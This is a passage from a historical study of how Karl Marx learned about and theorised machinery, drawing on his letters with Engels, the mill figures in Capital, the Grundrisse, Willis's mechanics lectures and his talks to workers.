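Engels was less help with the work itself. On 6 March 1862 Marx asked him what feeders were on circular frames, how to translate "gigs" into German, and what kinds of worker his mill employed and in what proportions. Marx wanted an example to show that the division of labour Adam Smith had described, the basis of manufacture, did not exist in a mechanised workshop. He wrote that Ure had already made this point and that only an example was missing. Engels acknowledged the letter about two days later but did not answer the questions.

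On 24 January 1863 Marx asked a more basic question. He had considerable doubts about the machinery section of his book, and he had never quite understood how the self-actor, or self-acting mule, had changed spinning. Mills already had steam power before the self-actor was introduced, and he wanted to know why the spinner had still needed to supply force of his own.

The spindles of a spinning mule stand on a long carriage. As the carriage rolls out, it stretches the threads while the spindles twist them. Then it rolls back, and the spindles wind up the finished yarn. In older mules the engine drove the outward run, but the spinner pushed the heavy carriage back himself and controlled the speed of the spindles so that the yarn wound evenly. The self-actor, which the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts developed between 1825 and 1830, performed these movements mechanically.

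Engels replied on 26 January with a long letter about Marx's debts and a bill for £100, but did not mention spinning. Marx did not wait for an answer, and on 28 January he sent Engels his own theory of what makes something a machine.

### The spinning mill in chapter nine

Marx made his most visible use of Manchester figures in chapter nine of *Capital*, where he calculated the rate of surplus value in a mill with 10,000 mule spindles. Each spindle produces a pound of yarn a week. In the later editions, Marx gives these figures for one week, in round numbers:

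| | £ |
|---|---|
| Cotton, 10,600 lb at 7¾d. | 342 |
| Wear and tear, 10 per cent a year on £10,000 | 20 |
| Rent | 6 |
| Coal, gas and oil | 10 |
| Wages | 52 |
| Surplus value | 80 |
| Price of the yarn, 10,000 lb at 12¼d. | 510 |

In Marx's theory the cotton, coal and worn machinery only pass their existing value on to the yarn, so he excluded their £378. That left £132 of new value, of which the workers received £52 and the owner kept £80. The rate of surplus value is 80 divided by 52, or about 154 per cent. In a ten-hour day the workers earned their wages in just under four hours and worked the other six for the owner.

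The result depends heavily on prices in April 1871. If cotton had cost a farthing more per pound and yarn had sold for the same price, the surplus would have fallen by £11 and the rate to about 133 per cent, with no change in the work done at the mill. Marx conceded in a footnote that the calculation was only an illustration and assumed that goods sold at their values. The choice of 10 per cent for wear matters less. At the 7½ per cent that Engels had called normal, the rate rises to about 163 per cent.

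Marx told his readers that the data came from "a Manchester spinner" and were reliable, but the source is less clear from his correspondence with Engels. On 7 May 1868 Marx asked Engels for more details of "your factory", which Marx had described on page 186 of the first edition, because he wanted to use the same mill to illustrate the rate of profit. Three days later Engels replied that Marx had got the information directly from Henry Ermen. The mill belonged to Engels's partner, Gottfried Ermen. Engels had nothing to do with it, and the younger Ermens had been forbidden to tell him anything about it.

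On 16 May Marx corrected him, saying that Engels himself had written those notes in Marx's notebook late one evening and that the notebook still existed. The notes he had received from an Ermen, Marx said, were mainly technical. The letter's editors agree with Marx. They found the figures in his manuscript of 1861–1863 with the words "Suggested by Engels", and date them to Marx's stay in Manchester in August and September 1861. Henry Ermen may still have been the original source, since Engels must have got the figures from somebody, but the only evidence for this is Engels's memory seven years later.

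Engels also pointed out a bad mistake in the first edition, which put the wear on the steam engine at £20 a week, or £1,040 a year. At a normal rate of 12½ per cent, the engine would have cost £8,320, when it could not have cost more than £2,000. Engels blamed this "completely absurd story" on Henry Ermen's memory, but if Marx was right about the notebook, Engels had written it down himself. Marx corrected the passage for the second edition of 1872 with further information from Engels, and the £20 now covers all the machinery, including the engine, which is reasonable.

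Engels could not supply the figure Marx most wanted in 1868, the amount of capital tied up at any one time in cotton and wages. He explained that manufacturers added up their sales for the year but did not calculate how often this capital turned over. He offered a rule of thumb of £2,000 to £2,500 of such capital for every £10,000 of machinery. Marx complained that what interested practical people in economics was far from what the theory needed. On 22 May Engels offered to find out more if Marx would put his questions precisely.

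### Did Marx ever enter a factory?

The historian Paul Johnson, who revived the charges about the Blue Books, also claimed in *Intellectuals* that Marx, as far as anyone knows, never set foot in a mill, factory or mine. The letters give this some support. Marx asked by post about things he could have seen in a spinning room, and in January 1863 he still did not know what a mule spinner did with his hands. None of the letters about mills mentions a visit to one.

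However, Marx had been going to Manchester since 1845, and Engels knew the insides of some local mills. It is quite possible that they made a mill visit neither man wrote about, since they wrote to each other when they were apart. But Engels had no say over Gottfried Ermen's spinning mill, which appears in *Capital*, so he could not simply have taken Marx round it.

The evidence is better for a visit after *Capital* came out. Franziska Kugelmann, the daughter of a friend of Marx, remembered touring a porcelain factory with Marx near Karlsbad, where her family stayed with him in 1874. Marx asked a man at a machine whether he did any other work, and the man said he had done nothing else for years. She was in her teens then and wrote this down decades later, so Marx's words may not be exact, but she had little reason to invent the visit. If she was right, Johnson's claim is false for Marx's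 life as a whole. Nobody has disproved it for the years before *Capital*, and Marx's question about the mule makes it fairly likely that he had never watched one closely.

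## From the notebooks to Capital, and the lectures Marx heard and gave, 1857–1868

In February 1858, shortly before he asked Engels how often mills replaced their machines, Marx was writing about machinery in the *Grundrisse*, a draft he wrote for himself that remained unpublished until 1939. One of his examples is a machine that costs £1,000 and lasts five years. He probably took the five-year lifespan from Babbage, whose figure Engels rejected in early March.

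### The overseer in the *Grundrisse*

Marx began with the difference between a hand tool and an automatic system of machinery. A worker acts on the material through a tool, and the result depends on his strength and skill. In an automatic system, the machine acts on the material, while the worker stands beside the process as its "watchman and regulator", supervising the machine and guarding against interruptions. He experiences the science behind its movements as a power that belongs to the machine, and so to its owner, rather than as knowledge of his own. In this sense, Marx thought, fixed capital absorbed society's accumulated knowledge and skill.

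Marx concluded from this that, as industry advanced, output would depend less on hours of labour and more on science and its application. Owners would still treat labour time as the measure of wealth, because surplus value consists of hours of unpaid work. He expected production for exchange to break down under this contradiction. Workers would then take over the surplus, and the hours that machines saved would become free time for everybody.

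Marx was predicting that workers would merely oversee production, and the British mills of the 1850s gave this only weak support. The returns he had published in 1857 showed that each worker was minding more spindles than in 1850, but also that the number of workers had grown. Marx named locomotives, telegraphs and self-acting mules in the passage, but he did not describe how any of them worked.

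Marx took the images of the watching worker and the automaton from Ure, and added the argument about who owns the knowledge. Just before the passage, he copied Ure's definition of a factory as workers of all ages watching over machines that one central force keeps in motion. He also copied Ure's stricter definition of the factory as a "vast automaton", which he had come across in Brussels, and reused it almost word for word a page or so later.

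Marx drew on Babbage to explain where machines come from. When an employer divides a job into steps, each step becomes more mechanical, until a mechanism can take the worker's place. He thought most machines had arisen this way, and that inventors could work directly from science only once industry was large enough to make invention a business. This fits awkwardly with his conclusion that science matters most, unless he meant the two accounts to cover different periods.

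The passage is best known for two English words, "general intellect", which Marx used once, in a sentence about how far social knowledge had become a direct force of production. The Italian philosopher Paolo Virno thought they echoed Aristotle and Rousseau. Pasquinelli, in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, proposes a closer source, the socialist William Thompson. Thompson used the phrase in an 1824 book on the distribution of wealth, where he warned that knowledge could become "an instrument, capable of being detached from labour and opposed to it". Pasquinelli also points to the March of Intellect, an 1820s campaign for popular education. *The London Magazine* wrote of the country's "general intellect" in 1828.

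Marx quoted the warning from Thompson's book in *Capital*, so Thompson is a likely source for the idea that knowledge can be turned against workers. The evidence that Marx took the words themselves from Thompson is weaker. A London magazine could use them in passing, so Marx might have picked them up from almost anything he read. He may also have given them less thought than his later readers have. Spence argues in *Marx against Marx* that the passage is mainly about fixed capital, and the famous sentence does begin with the development of fixed capital.

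According to Pasquinelli, Marx replaced the general intellect in *Capital* with the "collective worker", the body of workers whose combined abilities carry out a process. He also gave up the prediction that accumulated knowledge would bring capitalism down.

### Robert Willis's course

Marx's second large draft, the manuscript of 1861–1863, runs to more than 1,500 pages, according to Marx200's *Marx as a Migrant*. In January 1863 he was having trouble with its section on machinery, and on the 28th he wrote to Engels that he was adding to it because he had originally passed over some curious questions. To answer them, he had reread all his extracts on technology, including those from Poppe made in 1851. He was also attending Professor Willis's practical course for working men in Jermyn Street.

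Robert Willis (1800–1875) was a clergyman, a historian of cathedrals and a professor at Cambridge, where he had taught natural philosophy since 1837. From 1853 he also lectured on applied mechanics at the government's School of Mines in London. At twenty-one he published a pamphlet showing how a human player could hide inside a famous chess-playing "automaton".

Willis treated machines as ways of turning one motion into another. To him a crank converted back-and-forth motion into circular motion, or the reverse, whether it raised water, ground flour or sawed timber. Marsden (2004), in *The progeny of these two "Fellows"*, describes this science as geometry in motion, with force left out. Marsden thinks Willis spread it more through his demonstration lectures than through his books. London instrument makers built special apparatus for the lectures. The publisher's description of Willis's *Principles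 of Mechanism* (1841) also mentions the specially made devices he showed to huge audiences.

Marx called the Jermyn Street course "purely experimental" but did not describe any of the lectures. Given Willis's usual practice, Marx probably watched working models of gears, cranks and linkages. He had been reading about machines for eighteen years, but he told Engels that he still needed such demonstrations because he had the same trouble with mechanics as with languages. He understood the mathematical laws, but he found the simplest technical matter that he had to see for himself harder than the most complicated combinations. Four days earlier, he had asked Engels about one such matter, spinning before the self-actor.

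It is harder to tell what Willis contributed to Marx's theory. Marx wrote in the manuscript that the task of any mechanism is to convert the original motion into another form that suits the work. This is close to Willis's approach, but Marx could also have taken it from a handbook. Marx mainly wanted to know which part of the machine does the worker's job, and Willis deliberately left the purpose of machines out of his scheme.

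### What makes something a machine

Marx told Engels that there was considerable controversy over how a tool differs from a machine. English writers on mathematical mechanics called a tool a simple machine and a machine a complicated tool. Others distinguished the two by their source of power, with a person driving a tool and an animal, water, wind or steam driving a machine.

Marx rejected both definitions. The mathematicians' definition left out history, so it could not explain why machines had changed society when they did. The other, which classed a device by whether a person powered it, led to absurd results. An ox-drawn plough would count as a machine, but a hand-turned spinning jenny with many spindles would not. In *Capital*, Marx added the example of Claussen's circular loom, which made 96,000 picks a minute under a single worker. The same loom would be a tool when worked by hand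 and a machine when driven by steam. And because people had harnessed animals very early, production by machine would have come before handicraft.

In the letter, Marx blamed "German jackasses" for the conclusion about the plough. In *Capital*, he attributed the same view to Wilhelm Schulz, a German whose 1843 book he recommended in many respects.

Marx divided a developed machine into three parts. The motor, such as a steam engine or water wheel, supplies the motion. The transmission, made up of shafts, gears and belts, regulates the motion, changes its form where necessary and distributes it. The working machine acts on the material. Marx held that the industrial revolution began with the working machine.

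His best example is the spinning wheel. The spinner's foot turns the wheel while her hands draw out the fibres and twist them into thread. If a water wheel replaces her foot, she still makes one thread at a time, because her hands do the spinning. If a mechanism draws and twists the fibres, she only has to keep it moving, watch it and join broken threads, and her hands no longer limit the number of spindles. Marx noted that people in Germany had tried to make one spinner work two wheels with both hands and both feet, but this was too difficult. He wrote that spinners who could manage two threads were almost as scarce as two-headed men. The jenny spun with twelve to eighteen spindles from the start, even though a person still turned it.

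Someone grinding corn by hand, by contrast, only supplies force, and the stones do the rest. Animals and water could therefore take over early without disturbing society much, and the Romans already had water mills. By Marx's reasoning, a machine changed production when it took over work that had always needed a skilled hand. This fits spinning and sewing well but not locomotives and steamships, whose whole purpose is to move things, and he made an exception for them in the manuscript.

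### The clock and the mill

Rereading his extracts convinced Marx that two old machines had prepared the way for mechanised industry between the sixteenth century and the middle of the eighteenth. One was the clock, the first automatic device put to practical use, from which scholars worked out the theory of regular motion. Its makers combined craft skill with book learning. Marx believed that the clock had also given people the idea of using automatic devices in production, and he named the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson, whose experiments had stirred the imagination of the English. In the manuscript he asked what an age that measured value by labour time would be without the clock.

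Marx thought one could study the entire history of mechanics through the mill. As soon as water drove it, the mill had a separate motor, transmission and working part. *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* contains many pages on the mill, nearly all drawn from Poppe. Marx followed it from the mortar and pestle through animal mills to the automatic sieve of the early sixteenth century and the flywheel of the seventeenth. He ended with the Albion Mill in London, where two steam engines drove twenty pairs of stones until it burned down in 1791, and a water mill in Virginia that lifted, cleaned and ground the grain almost without human help. He then rearranged this history by century.

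These pages also show how Marx used his notes in *Capital*. There he traced the theory of the flywheel to mills that people worked by pushing and pulling a lever, and he cited "Faulhaber, 1625; De Caus, 1688". Both names and dates are in the manuscript, in an extract from Poppe, whom the footnote does not mention. A reader would have assumed that Marx had consulted the two seventeenth-century engineers, but his notes came from Poppe's 1807 summary of them.

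Marx changed his mind about Babbage between the drafts. In 1847 he had adopted Babbage's definition of the machine, and in 1858 he still agreed with him that most machines came from the division of labour. In the manuscript of 1861–1863 he wrote that this was only one of two routes. Spinning and weaving machines, with which the transformation of industry began, had developed directly from ancient tools, without anyone first splitting the spinner's or weaver's work into steps. In *Capital* he quoted Babbage's definition in one footnote, but in another he called it "altogether erroneous" to suppose that machines had at first taken over only operations which the division of labour had simplified. Pasquinelli maintains that Marx still followed Babbage closely on this point in *Capital*, but that reading fits the *Grundrisse* better.

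### The objection from steam

Alexander Redgrave, a factory inspector whom Marx trusted, provided evidence for a good objection to Marx's view that steam was of secondary importance. In April 1860 Redgrave reported that the early textile mills had to stand on streams with enough fall to turn a wheel, often far apart in the countryside. Only steam gathered factories in towns, and he called the steam engine "the parent of manufacturing towns". Without it, machine spinning might have remained a rural industry, limited by the supply of good streams. On this view, steam turned a set of inventions into the factory system.

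Marx could reply that John Wyatt's machine "to spin without fingers", brought out in 1735, was driven by an ass, and that Richard Arkwright's spinning mill ran on water from the beginning. James Watt patented the double-acting engine, the first that Marx thought suitable for driving industry generally, only in April 1784. Steam engines had existed since the end of the seventeenth century without causing an industrial revolution. Marx had read Redgrave and quoted this passage in *Capital*. He agreed that steam let owners concentrate production in towns, and in the manuscript he called its use as a motor the "second revolution".

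The reply holds for the beginning of mechanised spinning, which was Marx's actual claim. It is weaker on the spread of factories, where Redgrave's point stands. Marx also overstated his case when he wrote that the new machines had made a revolution in the steam engine necessary. He conceded in a footnote that Watt's first engine was already a great improvement, and that engine only raised water and brine. Some of the steam engine's progress therefore came from the needs of mines, not from spinning.

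### The machinery chapter

Chapter 15 of the English edition of *Capital* is devoted to machinery. Marx opened it by denying that owners use machines to lighten anyone's work. He then moved from the single machine to the factory. In a weaving shed, one engine drives many identical looms side by side. In a spinning or paper mill, the material passes through a series of different machines, each supplying the next, so the owner must match their numbers, sizes and speeds. A single machine can also do a whole series of hand jobs. One machine did the folding, gumming and embossing that four workers had once shared, and made more than 3,000 envelopes an hour.

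By now Marx also knew what a spinner had done at the mule, and he added that in fine-spinning mills a worker still helped to run the carriage in. He used Ure's automaton again, now as a "mechanical monster" whose body fills whole factories. He was less hopeful about the worker as overseer than in 1858, when he had written of people stepping aside from production and gaining free time. He now described watching the machine and correcting its mistakes as new labour for the worker. The inspectors' evidence about faster machines and harder work, which he used later in the chapter, had given him good reason for this change.

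Marx attached a long footnote on the history of technology to the sentence about Wyatt. He wrote that no critical history of technology existed, and that one would show how little any eighteenth-century invention was the work of a single individual. Charles Darwin had drawn attention to the organs that plants and animals use to sustain life. Marx thought the tools people use to sustain their lives deserved the same attention. He expected the history of these tools to be easier to write because, as the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico had observed, human beings made their own history but not nature's. Marx also thought that the way people work on nature helps explain their social relations and the ideas they form about them.

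In the manuscript, Marx had copied Darwin's remark that a knife for cutting all sorts of things can have almost any shape, while a tool for one purpose needs a particular one. He used it to explain why tools multiply and become specialised as employers divide up the work.

Marx had copied out much of Poppe's *History of Technology*, but it was not the critical history he said nobody had written, because Poppe did not ask what the inventions had done to relations between masters and workers. Marx never wrote that history himself. His closest attempt was his account of the mill, in which he connected Dutch windmills with flat rivers and the American flour trade with automatic milling. He did not entirely follow his own advice, since in the same chapter he credits Wyatt with beginning the industrial revolution and praises the greatness of Watt's genius.

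### What Marx told workers about machines

Marx attended Willis's course in Jermyn Street as a member of the audience. His own talks to workers were on political economy, and he discussed machinery in them to explain wages, unemployment and working hours. There is no record of him lecturing on technology itself.

In December 1847 Marx spoke to the German Workers' Society in Brussels. He printed these talks in his newspaper in April 1849 as *Wage Labour and Capital*, so his spoken wording may have differed. He said that a cotton-spinning machine is a machine for spinning cotton, and that it becomes capital only under certain social relations. He explained why employers keep buying machines with much the same argument about undercutting rivals that he had copied from Babbage in 1845. Babbage had expected wages to recover, but Marx told his audience that machines replaced skilled workers with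 unskilled ones, men with women, and adults with children.

He lectured again in London in 1850 and 1851, in a crowded room in Great Windmill Street. In a memoir quoted in *Karl Marx's Life 1850–1860* (2015), Liebknecht recalled that Marx lectured on political economy and already set out all the main outlines of the system he later presented in *Capital*. That is hard to believe, because Marx didn't work out his theory of surplus value until the *Grundrisse*. Liebknecht was probably reading the later book back into his memories.

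In June 1865 Marx addressed the General Council of the International, the workers' association founded in London the year before. He was answering a member, John Weston, who thought that workers gained nothing by winning higher wages. None of the fourteen numbered parts of the talk, *Value, Price and Profit*, in Marx and Engels's *Volume 20 Marx and Engels 1864 1868* has machinery in its title, but Marx twice used machines as examples. When power looms halved the labour needed to weave a piece of cloth, the hand-loom weaver's work lost half its value, even though he now worked seventeen or eighteen hours a day. Marx also argued that higher wages could lead employers to bring in machines. When farm wages rose in the 1850s, farmers bought machinery and needed fewer labourers.

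Marx came closest to lecturing on machines on 28 July 1868, ten months after *Capital* appeared, when he opened the General Council's discussion of what machinery did in the hands of capitalists. The Council was preparing for a congress in Brussels. According to the minutes, he said that machines had produced the opposite of every result people had expected. Instead of shortening the working day, they had lengthened it to sixteen or eighteen hours. They had also drawn women and children into the factories, which he did not think wrong in itself, though he condemned the conditions they worked in. He said nothing about motors, transmissions or working machines. In a resolution he drafted for the congress two weeks later, he called machinery a powerful means of despotism in the capitalists' hands, but said it also created the material conditions for replacing wage labour.
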